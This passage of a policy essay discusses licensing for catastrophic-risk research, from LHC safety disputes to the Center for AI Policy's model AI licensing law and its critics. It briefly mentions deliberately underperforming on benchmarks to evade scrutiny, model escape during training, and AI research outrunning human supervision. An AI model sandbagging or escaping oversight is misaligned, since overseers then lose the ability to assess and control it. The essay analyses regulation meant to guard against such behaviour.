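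Wagner appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against him on different grounds in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To bring a claim in a US federal court, a person must show a credible threat of harm that the defendant causes and that the court can remedy. The judges wrote, "Speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in fact" (quoted in the particle physics magazine Symmetry, 2010). They added that an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN. Opponents also sued in Switzerland, Germany and the European Court of Human Rights, and Arvidsson reports that none of those courts examined the danger either.

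*Sancho* therefore doesn't show whether the LHC was safe. Even a victory would have achieved little, because the environmental statute requires agencies to write an assessment but not to act on it, and they could have submitted CERN's report. A licensing law avoids some of these obstacles by making the applicant come to the agency, so no outsider has to prove an injury before anyone looks at the evidence. But agency officials who are not physicists then have to judge a physics argument, which the courts avoided doing.

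### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. The probability an agency needs is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The first term covers the cases in which the report is right, and the second covers those in which it contains a serious error.

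In their illustration, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. The next table varies the example. All the numbers are illustrative. In the last two rows, the argument has two parts and fails only if both fail.

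| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report taken at face value | 1 in a billion | 0 | Irrelevant | 1 in a billion |
| Possible flaw included | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Report calls disaster impossible | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Second argument, fully independent | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |
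| Second argument, which also fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

A more precise calculation hardly helps, since even a report that concludes disaster is impossible could be wrong, which leaves the overall risk at one in a million. A second argument helps a great deal, provided it does not share the first one's mistakes. The three layers of the 2008 black-hole analysis are valuable for this reason, and an agency can ask for a second argument of this kind.

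Ord and colleagues base their estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed partly on retractions. A statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Papers can contain serious errors without being retracted, so the true error rate may be higher. But the safety of a famous collider attracts more checking than an ordinary medical paper, and physics may have a lower error rate than medicine, so the figure is only a rough guide. Longer arguments also have more chances for error. The CERN team's strangelet calculation took about 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

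An estimate can be wrong because of an error in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. The Castle Bravo error is the most relevant to a licensing agency, since the designers were experts who knew the stakes.

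The least certain number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea of it for the LHC, but they calculate how low it would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, then with a population of 6.5 billion the overall risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

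That gives the flaw too much weight, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is mistaken. Finding the mistake only leaves an assessor with the other evidence. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, their new limit on the risk was lower than the CERN team's. One case proves little, but it shows that 0.15% could be far too high as well as too low. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny reported risk is unreliable than for producing a better estimate.

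A licensing law would need to require a plausible mechanism for a disaster scenario before an applicant had to answer it. This requirement addresses the common objection that the reasoning above would prohibit everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can describe how a dropped pencil might do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so the two possibilities cancel out. The collider's critics could at least cite physics papers in which strangelets and small black holes were theoretically possible.

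### Arvidsson's review of reliability

Arvidsson proposes that an outside reviewer, such as a court or an agency, examine how reliable a risk assessment is without deciding whose physics is right or calculating a probability. If there is reasonable doubt that the assessment is reliable enough at present, the project has to wait. The method adapts one that Johnson designed for judges deciding whether to halt an experiment, and it consists of four "deficiency factors".

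*Defective theoretical groundings* are large errors in the underlying science. A reviewer who cannot follow the mathematics can still check how old a theory is, how often experts have revised it and whether they still disagree about it. For the LHC, the reviewer would have noticed a flurry of papers confirming and disputing the claim that small black holes evaporate. Such a flurry is a sensible warning sign, but it can mislead, because a public dispute may prompt papers on a question that most specialists consider settled.

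*Faulty scientific work* covers smaller mistakes, such as wrong calculations, poor data and unjustified assumptions. The reviewer applies the flawed-argument formula here, looking at how many steps the argument has, how complex they are and whether critics have already found errors. The physicist Adrian Kent, for example, found mistakes in how different versions of the RHIC papers stated their risk figures. They may only have been typesetting errors, but the people responsible for checking had missed them.

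*Credulity and neglect* concern the assessors' honest misjudgements. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and an organisation can make this worse by rushing its staff or ignoring dissent. Arvidsson cites the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which found NASA's culture as much to blame as the physical failure. Those investigators could work backwards from an accident, but a reviewer assessing a laboratory before anything has gone wrong will find it much harder to tell a dangerous culture from an ordinary one.

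Under *bias and influence*, the reviewer looks for conflicts of interest by asking who employs the assessors and whether a finding of danger would damage their careers or research. CERN employees carried out much of the LHC safety review. The physicist Francesco Calogero noted that excluding everyone with a stake may also exclude everyone who understands the subject. He proposed setting up two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and one to argue that the experiment is dangerous, and having them criticise each other's work. This does not require neutral experts, because the teams have a reason to find each other's mistakes.

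Arvidsson rightly sees the last two factors mainly as reasons to examine the science more closely, since a biased author can still produce a correct calculation. But bias makes some errors more likely, and agency staff can investigate it without training in physics.

The method delays a project rather than banning it permanently. During the delay, theories can mature and critics can search for flaws, so the factors that stopped the project can later support starting it. Arvidsson considers a wait of 100 years reasonable in some cases, because a century is short compared with humanity's possible future. But the same comparison would justify a wait of 1,000 years, so it can't determine how long to wait. A better guide is whether anyone is likely to learn something during the delay. If no one funds the review, or if only the experiment itself could settle the question, even a long delay may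 not make the assessment more reliable.

The method could apply to other fields. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. Their secret report found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and no outsider reviewed it. Arvidsson argues that a reviewer could have delayed the test because of that call for further work. The scientists who cooled a cubic metre of copper in 2014, making it the coldest object of its size in the known universe, seem to have written no assessment of whether this might be dangerous. A reviewer would have had nothing to review, so the method depends on a law that first requires applicants to produce an assessment.

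### Posner's price on extinction

A reliability review does not establish how much risk is worth taking. Posner tried to answer that question for RHIC with cost-benefit analysis. The method multiplies the cost of extinction by the annual probability of a strangelet disaster to get an expected loss per year, then compares that loss with the value of the research. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports that Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more.

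The table multiplies that price by upper limits that physicists had published by 2005. Parson gives the Brookhaven and CERN figures. Because the table uses upper limits, the real expected loss could be much smaller, or zero.

| Source of the limit | Annual probability, at most | Expected loss per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 50,000 | $12 billion |
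| Brookhaven, main case | 1 in 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| CERN team | 1 in 500 million | $1.2 million |
| Brookhaven, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 500 billion | $1,200 |
| Tegmark and Bostrom | 1 in a trillion | $600 |

Suppose, for illustration, that RHIC's research was worth $100 million a year more than it cost. The machine would then pass the test if the annual risk was below 1 in 6 million. It would pass under the CERN team's limit but fail under Brookhaven's main one. If the chance of a flawed argument adds one in a million to the annual risk, the expected loss is at least $600 million a year, and the machine fails under either limit.

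### Objections to expected-loss reasoning

Critics of this reasoning say the probabilities are arbitrary. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that attaching probabilities to catastrophes such as nuclear annihilation misleads everyone, and that people can only tell stories about them. Phillips-Robins replies that officials cannot avoid the question, because every decision implies a probability. For example, an agency that lets a collider run is acting as if the risk were small enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It similarly argues that doing nothing is itself a choice, and that rough expert judgements are all anyone has to base the decision on.

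The reply shows that the agency has to decide, but not that its number contains any information. If officials derive a probability from a decision, they cannot use that probability to justify the decision. Reporting a range, such as the one in the table, is more honest. The agency can act on the range if every value in it supports the same decision. Otherwise, as with RHIC, the calculation at least shows which figure matters most.

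Valuing the loss is a different problem. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs every benefit, so no project that someone can connect with extinction would be allowed. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, because anyone could win an argument just by naming a big enough disaster. Phillips-Robins considers an infinite value implausible, since people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things. But finite estimates vary widely. Posner's $600 trillion is only about $92,000 for each of 6.5 billion people. At $10 million per life, which is closer to what US regulators use, the loss would be more than a hundred times larger. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, considers even that too low because it leaves out the people who would never be born.

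Phillips-Robins recommends treating the result as an indication and also asking for a convincing argument in words. An extraordinary claim about stakes should also lower confidence in the estimate behind it. These worries matter most when the probability is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the accusation of Pascal's mugging has little force.

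An agency that concentrates on disaster can neglect the benefits of research. Nobody knows how to put a monetary value on a discovery in basic physics, and Posner observed that this helped the physicists, who could call their research uniquely important without having to value it. In other fields, the research may itself help prevent a catastrophe. Work on new pathogens might start a pandemic or help to stop one, so refusing a licence is not necessarily the safer choice.

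For many projects, the relevant benefit is only what society loses by waiting. Ord argued in 2008 that a delay of "a decade or five" would preserve almost all the value of the LHC while allowing a better safety report. If a delay costs $1 billion and extinction costs $600 trillion, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 600,000. A delay lowers the probability only if the experiment is dangerous and the extra work would reveal the danger. It therefore makes most sense when critics have identified a specific weakness that more research could resolve.

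### Three decision rules

The law must specify how the agency should use this evidence. It could require a cost-benefit analysis, set a maximum risk that no applicant may exceed, or adopt the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. These rules differ most when the applicant cannot give a credible probability of extinction.

| Rule | Question for the agency | Result if the applicant has no credible number |
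|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Do the expected benefits exceed the expected losses? | The agency must supply its own range, and a missing risk can easily count as zero |
| Fixed ceiling | Is the total risk below the legal limit? | Refusal if the applicant must prove it is, permission if the agency must prove it is not |
| Precaution, with the burden on the applicant | Has the applicant answered every credible disaster scenario to the required standard? | Delay or refusal, unless an argument without numbers meets the standard |

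A cost-benefit rule gives applicants a reason not to estimate the probability of extinction. Critics can multiply a published probability by the value of humanity, but they have no figure to use if the applicant only claims "no risk". The US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks down to zero, according to Phillips-Robins. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the agency to use the least favourable credible estimate whenever the applicant offers none, which would give applicants a reason to produce a better one.

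A fixed ceiling on the probability of extinction makes licensing decisions easier to predict and treats applicants alike. Nuclear regulators use numerical safety goals, but they can base their estimates partly on how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has such data on strangelets, the hypothetical particles that some people feared colliders could create. If the ceiling applies only to the applicant's own estimate, anyone with an optimistic model can meet it. If the estimate must also include the chance that the safety argument is flawed, a limit of 1 in a billion may be impossible to meet, because few arguments are that reliable. The law would also need a limit on the total risk from all projects, since a thousand projects that each carry a risk of 1 in 10 million create a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000.

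The precautionary principle has many versions. Arvidsson describes the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which apply the principle when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The Commission distinguished this from a demand for zero risk. The lawyer Lehmann goes further and would forbid any experiment that endangers the Earth "to any extent". No applicant could meet that standard if a theoretical possibility of harm counts as endangering the Earth.

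Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks. A regulator who always avoided the worst possible outcome would have to refuse a heart drug that would save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious long-term harm. When both action and inaction could lead to catastrophe, the principle offers no guidance. This criticism is convincing against precaution as a general guide to policy, but weaker against a licensing rule, under which an agency decides only whether one applicant has done enough to justify one project. The agency still needs a way to consider what might be lost by refusing.

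If the burden of proof is on the applicant, the applicant loses when the evidence is inadequate. How much evidence is adequate is a separate question, and it matters more. The plaintiffs in *Sancho* complained that nobody had absolutely refuted their scenarios, but science usually cannot refute a scenario absolutely. The philosophers Petrenko and McArthur would accept a scenario as refuted once numerous studies had failed to bear out its predictions, and they concluded that CERN had met this test. But studies that share an assumption can all be wrong together, so their independence matters more than their number.

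A law could also divide the burden of proof. Arvidsson describes a treaty proposal by the legal scholar Wilson in which a body of experts first decides whether there are reasonable grounds for concern. The project's supporters have to refute those grounds only if the experts find them. This would spare ordinary researchers from having to disprove imaginary disasters. It also suits an applicant who has no numerical estimate of the risk, who could still succeed with several independent arguments, outside reviewers and answers to the known objections. The LHC's 2008 safety case might have met the requirements for independent arguments and answers to objections, but CERN's role in its own review would have counted against it.

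Some drafters have set a much stricter rule for the most serious class. Kohler's Prototype Regulation, a published template that covers research and technology in general, would allow a project that carries an existential risk only if it counters a different existential risk that is more likely. Ordinary benefits would not count, so a collider with a recognised existential risk could not qualify however much physicists might learn from it. Arvidsson objects that the rule requires two probabilities when even one may be impossible to estimate. An applicant with no credible estimate would always fail. The agency would also have to check both estimates as carefully as any other part of the safety argument, because an applicant with two poor ones might pass.

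## Granting, conditioning, limiting, refusing and withdrawing a licence

After weighing the evidence about a project, an agency can approve it, attach conditions, license a smaller version, refuse it, or stop work that it approved earlier. The statute should specify what the agency must find before taking each step. Otherwise applicants cannot tell what to prove, and an appeals board has no standard for checking the decision.

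The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) is a useful example because it was meant to cover the whole process, from registering a project to imprisoning people who defy a refusal. The group posted this model law in March 2024 and published a revision, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* says that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and calls for regulation that would build the capacity to shut projects down.

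### The agency and its tiers

The 2024 draft would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an Administrator whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the draft, describes strict conflict-of-interest rules. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Such rules can also exclude the people who understand the subject best, as Calogero warned about the LHC review. To attract staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary in many posts.

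| Tier | Systems it covers | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; initially, under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, 10^24 operations or more | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Obtain licences |
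| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency writes within 30 months |

The scheme uses compute only as a first filter. The developer of a medium-concern system registers who will train it, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they will use. If the system reaches 80% on any listed benchmark in a monthly test, the developer must stop training and report the result, and the system moves up to the high tier. A system could pass 80% the day after one test and keep training for almost a month before the next, so a fast-improving system would need more frequent testing.

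For the top tier, the agency would consider whether the developer has mathematical proof that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended. It would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Zvi doubts that any system in this tier could pass with the methods available. If none could, the tier would amount to a ban, and Congress would have left the agency to decide what the ban covers.

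### Four licences for one system

Under the draft, the developer of a high-concern system needs separate licences, called permits, for the hardware, for training, for holding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. Each licence covers a particular set of hardware, a particular training plan, a particular set of weights or a particular group of users, and a substantial change requires a new application. Developers of specialised tools, such as fraud detectors and navigation systems, can use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

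To get a training licence, the developer describes the most capable system it intends to build, explains why building it would be safe, and offers a theory that predicts how the system's abilities will develop. It also files a compute budget, a schedule, a plan for dealing with results that contradict the predictions, and a description of its measures to keep out intruders and contain the model. For deployment, the developer presents evidence of robust alignment and plans for tracing misuse, monitoring the system and shutting it down. The agency may also require outside audits, liability insurance or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the developer's computers.

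The draft has no fixed standard for approval. The agency scores each application on these points and on the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. It writes the scoring criteria itself and updates them at least once a year. Zvi worries that officials could add up ticked boxes and treat a high total as proof of safety. In a simple average, an applicant that scores 10 for insurance and 0 for preventing theft gets the same result as one that scores 5 on both, even though insurance cannot recover a stolen model. A minimum score on each essential point would prevent this.

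The agency randomly selects a panel of three human officials, whom the draft calls AI Judges, to evaluate each application within 60 days with help from private technical experts. The panel can approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A rejected applicant can appeal to a permanent appeals board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to court.

Random selection makes a panel harder to lobby, but it rewards applicants who keep trying. Suppose that each judge has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, that the judges err independently, and that two votes are enough. The chance that the panel approves the project is

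3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

An applicant who takes the same project to three different panels has a 28% chance of getting approval from at least one. Sending each repeat application to the original panel would remove most of the advantage of reapplying.

Zvi also finds the appeals system backwards, because it gives companies extra chances when the worst error is to approve a dangerous system. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because the worst error there is to punish an innocent person. The draft partly offsets this problem by giving a second official legal standing to contest an agency head who is not cautious enough, as Jules Robins, another reader whom Zvi quotes, points out. Robins fears that confidentiality rules could hinder this official.

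### An invented project, from registration to suspension

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to train a model that designs laboratory experiments. It expects to use 4 × 10^24 operations, which puts the model in the medium tier, so it registers the plan and starts training. In the third monthly test, the model scores 84% on a listed benchmark. Larkfield stops training and reports the result, and the model moves to the high tier.

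Larkfield now applies for licences for its hardware, the rest of the training and the weights. The judges return the training application because it predicts only "moderate improvement", which almost any result would fit. Larkfield replaces this with a forecast that the score will stay below 90%. On day 55, the panel grants the licence on three conditions: Larkfield must pass an outside penetration test before it resumes, use no more than 5 × 10^24 operations in total, and halt if the score reaches 90%.

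After training, Larkfield applies to release the model to the public. The panel's experts find that determined users can get around the model's safeguards. The judges conclude that the evidence supports access for people whom Larkfield can identify and hold to account, but not for anonymous users. They license deployment to 40 named research institutes for 12 months.

Five months later, a reseller gives 600 outsiders access without checking who they are. Larkfield discovers this in its logs and tells the agency. Under the draft, managers who knowingly broke the licence condition would have committed a felony, but Larkfield's managers did not know about the reseller. Zvi mentions suspending licences only as one of the draft's emergency powers, and using those would be a drastic response to a fault in one sales channel. An ordinary suspension clause would work better. S. 1217, the 1977 recombinant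 DNA bill, had one that gave the licence holder a chance to be heard, and a modern version could let the agency act before the hearing when the danger is immediate.

Under such a clause, the agency suspends the reseller's access the same day, lets the 40 institutes keep theirs and gives Larkfield two weeks to respond. It lifts the suspension after an auditor confirms that the company now checks every account. If Larkfield had deleted the logs, the agency would have had grounds to revoke the licence, because it could no longer rely on anything the company reported.

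### The finding behind each decision

The draft leaves most of the criteria to the agency. A legislature could write them into the statute along these lines:

| Decision | Finding that supports it | Reasons the agency should give |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The applicant has answered every credible route to serious harm | The evidence that settled each one, and any remaining doubts |
| Grant with conditions | The project is acceptable only if the holder takes particular precautions | The danger that each condition addresses, and how inspectors will check it |
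| Limit scale, place, duration or access | The evidence supports a smaller project than the applicant proposed | The point at which the evidence runs out, and what would justify a wider licence |
| Refuse | A credible danger remains that no condition or limit would reduce enough | The danger, the alternatives that the agency considered, and what a new application would need |
| Suspend | The agency has reasonable grounds to think that a breach, an accident or new knowledge has made the work unsafe | The event, the activities that must stop, and what would end the suspension |
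| Revoke | The holder has committed a serious breach or deceived the agency, or cannot correct the danger | The proof, the holder's reply, why suspension is not enough, and what must happen to dangerous materials |

Each kind of limit suits a different danger. Restricting access reduces misuse, and restricting where the work is done reduces the number of people an accident could reach. A short licence makes sense when better evidence is expected soon. Limiting the scale helps if a small version of the project is much safer than a large one, but it doesn't help if the first run could be catastrophic, as critics feared with the colliders. In that case the agency has to approve or refuse the experiment.

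Publishing the full reasons for a decision can be dangerous, because readers may learn how to do a virus experiment from an explanation of why it is too risky. The agency can give the full reasons to the applicant and the appeals board, and publish a version without the technical details.

Suspension should require less evidence than revocation because wrongly suspending a safe project does less damage than wrongly revoking its licence. The formula for choosing between risk classes, *D* / (*D* + *L*), also gives the probability of danger above which the agency should act, where *D* is the cost of stopping a safe project and *L* is the expected harm from letting a dangerous one continue. If *L* is $200 million and a short suspension costs $2 million, the agency should suspend the licence when the probability is above about 1%. If revocation costs $500 million, it should revoke only above about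 71%. When *L* is the loss of humanity, both thresholds fall almost to zero, so the requirement for a plausible mechanism also applies to suspension and revocation.

### What a licence covers and how long it lasts

A legislature can license the person or company, the site, or the project. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for focusing AI regulation mainly on companies and less on particular models and uses. A company licence lets the agency examine habits that affect every project, such as how managers treat staff who report problems. It also spares the company repeated applications. But a well-run company can still propose a reckless experiment, and a company licence alone would not require the agency to review it.

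A site licence, which S. 1217 used, suits dangers that a facility can contain. A project licence lets the agency judge what people intend to make, but requires a new review for each project. The 2024 draft's hardware licence resembles a site licence, its training and deployment licences cover projects, and its scoring takes the applicant's reputation into account. This combination makes sense for the most dangerous class, provided the agency does not ask for the same documents each time.

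Licensing each stage separately lets the agency use what it learned from one stage when it decides on the next. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training ends, so a single licence granted at the start would approve the model's release based on a forecast of its capabilities. The *US DIP Brief* from ControlAI, another advocacy group, divides the licences differently and includes one for computing providers and one for developers who build applications on a licensed model.

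The drawback is delay, because a developer who files the draft's four applications one after another waits 240 days if each review takes the full 60. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, a competitor could match the system by then with less than a third of the compute. Filing some applications together would save time, and so would clearly defining which changes need a new licence. Under the draft, a developer who adds "features" to a system beyond those in its training licence must apply again, and Zvi could not tell what counts as a feature.

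The law must also settle how long a licence lasts. The holder of a fixed-term licence has to justify continuing when it expires, whereas work under an open-ended licence continues unless the agency finds a reason to stop it, which busy officials may never look for. Fixed terms therefore suit activities that continue for years while knowledge about the risk changes, such as offering an AI model to the public. Renewal can be brief if the holder only has to report accidents, changes to the project and new research on its risks. For a single experiment, it makes more sense for the licence to last until the work ends and to require the researchers to report at set points before they continue.

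Letting a licence expire does little to control anything that people can copy. If a company publishes a model's weights, the agency can withdraw the licence, but it cannot retrieve the copies. Under the draft, the agency must consider this problem along with the benefits of open development, and it may not decide automatically either way. Zvi argues that the draft's criteria would nevertheless exclude dangerous open models, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer trace users, prevent modifications or shut the model down.

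### When the agency misses its deadline

According to Zvi, the drafters anticipated that the agency might lack the capacity to decide within 60 days, but *RTFB* mentions no default outcome if it misses that deadline. Since the work is unlawful without a licence, the applicant would presumably have to keep waiting.

In the EU, many class 2 projects with modified micro-organisms may start if the regulator has not replied by a deadline, but class 3 and 4 projects need explicit consent. This division would suit other technologies too. If silence meant consent for dangerous projects, an agency that receives 25 applications a month and can review 20 would eventually let five a month start without review. Companies could deliberately raise that number by flooding the agency with applications. But treating silence as refusal lets officials block a project without giving a reason.

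For dangerous projects, the law can keep the work on hold while pressing the agency to decide. It could let the applicant ask the appeals board to order a decision by a set date, and refund the fee if the agency is late. A deadline also needs a clear starting point, because officials can otherwise avoid it by repeatedly calling applications incomplete. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law for AI that treats patients, limits the time for checking whether an application is complete and then guarantees a final decision within 90 days.

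### Penalties and emergency powers

Under the 2024 draft, people who train a system after the agency has refused a licence commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. The same applies to those who knowingly break a licence condition, lie in an application or ignore an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying is only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Zvi is right to dislike the incentive this creates, because a developer who expects a refusal risks far less by not applying. The penalty for knowingly working without a licence should be at least as high as for defying a refusal. Deliberately doing badly on a benchmark to avoid scrutiny is also a misdemeanour in the draft, even though it defeats the test that determines whether a developer needs a licence.

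Victims could also sue. The draft imposes strict liability, with possible punitive damages, and a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the system's misbehaviour was unforeseeable.

By declaring an emergency, the president could suspend licences, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier AI work. The declaration would last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. In *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Chilson calls these powers dictatorial and objects that the Administrator alone could shut down the industry for six months. Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the Administrator's orders would lapse after two months without presidential approval. That is a real limit, but two months is still a long time for one official to be able to close an industry.

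Zvi defends the emergency powers by arguing that a president facing an imminent catastrophe would act with or without a statute. If so, written powers are better than improvised ones because they can include limits. However, the draft's list ends by allowing any other action the Administrator considers necessary and consistent with the statute, which weakens the limits.

### Objections to the agency's discretion

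Critics objected most to how much the draft left to officials. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "abjectly unconstitutional", though that is for the courts to decide. Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, complained that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions. Zvi, who supports most of the bill, shares this worry. A company could spend a fortune preparing to train a system without knowing what score it needed, and officials could use the reputation criterion to punish a political enemy or keep out newcomers. This is the most convincing criticism of the draft because both an opponent and a supporter make it.

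Zvi also makes a case for discretion. Companies can exploit any set of mechanical rules, and if officials are not allowed to consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, the rules have to be stricter for everyone. A statute could combine rules and discretion by setting minimum requirements for every applicant, leaving the rest to officials' judgement, and requiring written findings that an appeals board can check.

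On June 12, 2026, according to LawAI, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), published in August by the advocacy group ARI, reported that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. That is a serious risk, but the government was already blocking models without a licensing statute. A statute that required the government to state its findings and reasons would at least let companies contest them.

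Chilson also claimed that the bill would cover weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe answered that it explicitly exempts such systems. According to Zvi, weather forecasting is on the list of uses that qualify for the fast-track form, so the burden would be small but a developer might still have to apply. Chilson objected that open-source projects would have to verify their users' identities. Green-Lowe called this false, arguing that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point settles whether they would have to check identities.

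His short letter did not address two of Chilson's other complaints. One is that the agency would be funded by its own fines and fees, which would give it a reason to impose them. Paying the fines into the general budget would solve most of that problem. The other is that the Administrator could easily tighten rules but would struggle to loosen them. The history of recombinant DNA supports this complaint, since NIH spent years relaxing rules it came to think unnecessary. Zvi likewise wants the yearly review of the high-concern thresholds to check whether each is still needed, as well as whether it is strict enough.

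Congress can disapprove an agency's rule, and US law then prevents the agency from reissuing one that is substantially the same. Under the draft, changing one threshold or penalty by 20% would make it count as a different rule. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^24 operations, the agency could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24. Zvi agrees with Chilson about this clause and would delete it.

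### The 2025 revision and the end of its sponsor

The revision narrowed the law and gave private auditors a central role, as the Center for AI Policy (2025) explained when it released the text.

| | 2024 draft | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration | Frontier AI Administration |
| Coverage | Tiers based initially on compute, then on capabilities | General-purpose systems whose developers spend at least $1 billion on training |
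| Evidence | Panels score the application, with help from private experts | Independent auditors certify the safeguards, and the agency reviews their audit |
| Emergencies | Broad powers for the president and the Administrator | Set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties |

The $1 billion threshold addresses the complaint that the law would burden small developers, but it would lose its effect as quickly as a fixed compute threshold. At the same sixfold yearly improvement and constant computing prices, a system that costs $1 billion to train will cost about $28 million two years later. With auditors, the agency would need to hire fewer experts. But auditors would have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, so the agency's power to demand further safeguards matters. According to the announcement, this review would happen before deployment, which is too late for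 dangers that arise during training, such as theft of the model or its escape.

Neither version became law. The 2024 draft had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson wrote about it. That July, Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) put forward narrower ideas on cybersecurity, emergency planning and whistleblowers, and acknowledged that the election year made major legislation harder to pass. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still presented the revised bill as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity, but invited congressional offices to split off any part they liked.

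The Center then ran out of money. Green-Lowe announced that it would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days, and it did close. A former employee's account, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blames the Center for hiring too quickly, lacking technical expertise and losing two founding members over disagreements about direction, and blames donors for preferring research to lobbying. The Center's staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, and three times an office accepted their changes to a draft bill. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comparable framework.

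By mid-2026, other drafters were proposing parts of the same design. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill under which a Commerce Department official would license the auditors. ARI would have the government go to court to halt a dangerous system, so a judge would decide, but this may be slow in an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails testing, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one.

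## When an AI project would need a licence

The plans from Anthropic and OpenAI both concern deployment, which comes late in an AI model's life. By then, the company has gathered the computers, trained the model and probably used it internally. After deployment, other people may modify it. A law could require a licence at any of these points. An earlier licence can prevent more kinds of harm, but the agency has to decide when it knows less about the model.

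| Point of control | Harms that a refusal could prevent | Evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or operating large computing capacity | Secret training runs | Size of the facility, its owner and its customers |
| Starting a training run | Theft or escape during training, and any harm that needs the finished model | The training plan, security measures and forecasts from smaller models |
| Use inside the company | Break-ins by the company's own agents, misuse by staff, AI research that outruns human supervision | Tests of the trained model |
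| Release | Misuse by the public, and copying that nobody can reverse | The same tests, plus records of internal use and any outside audit |
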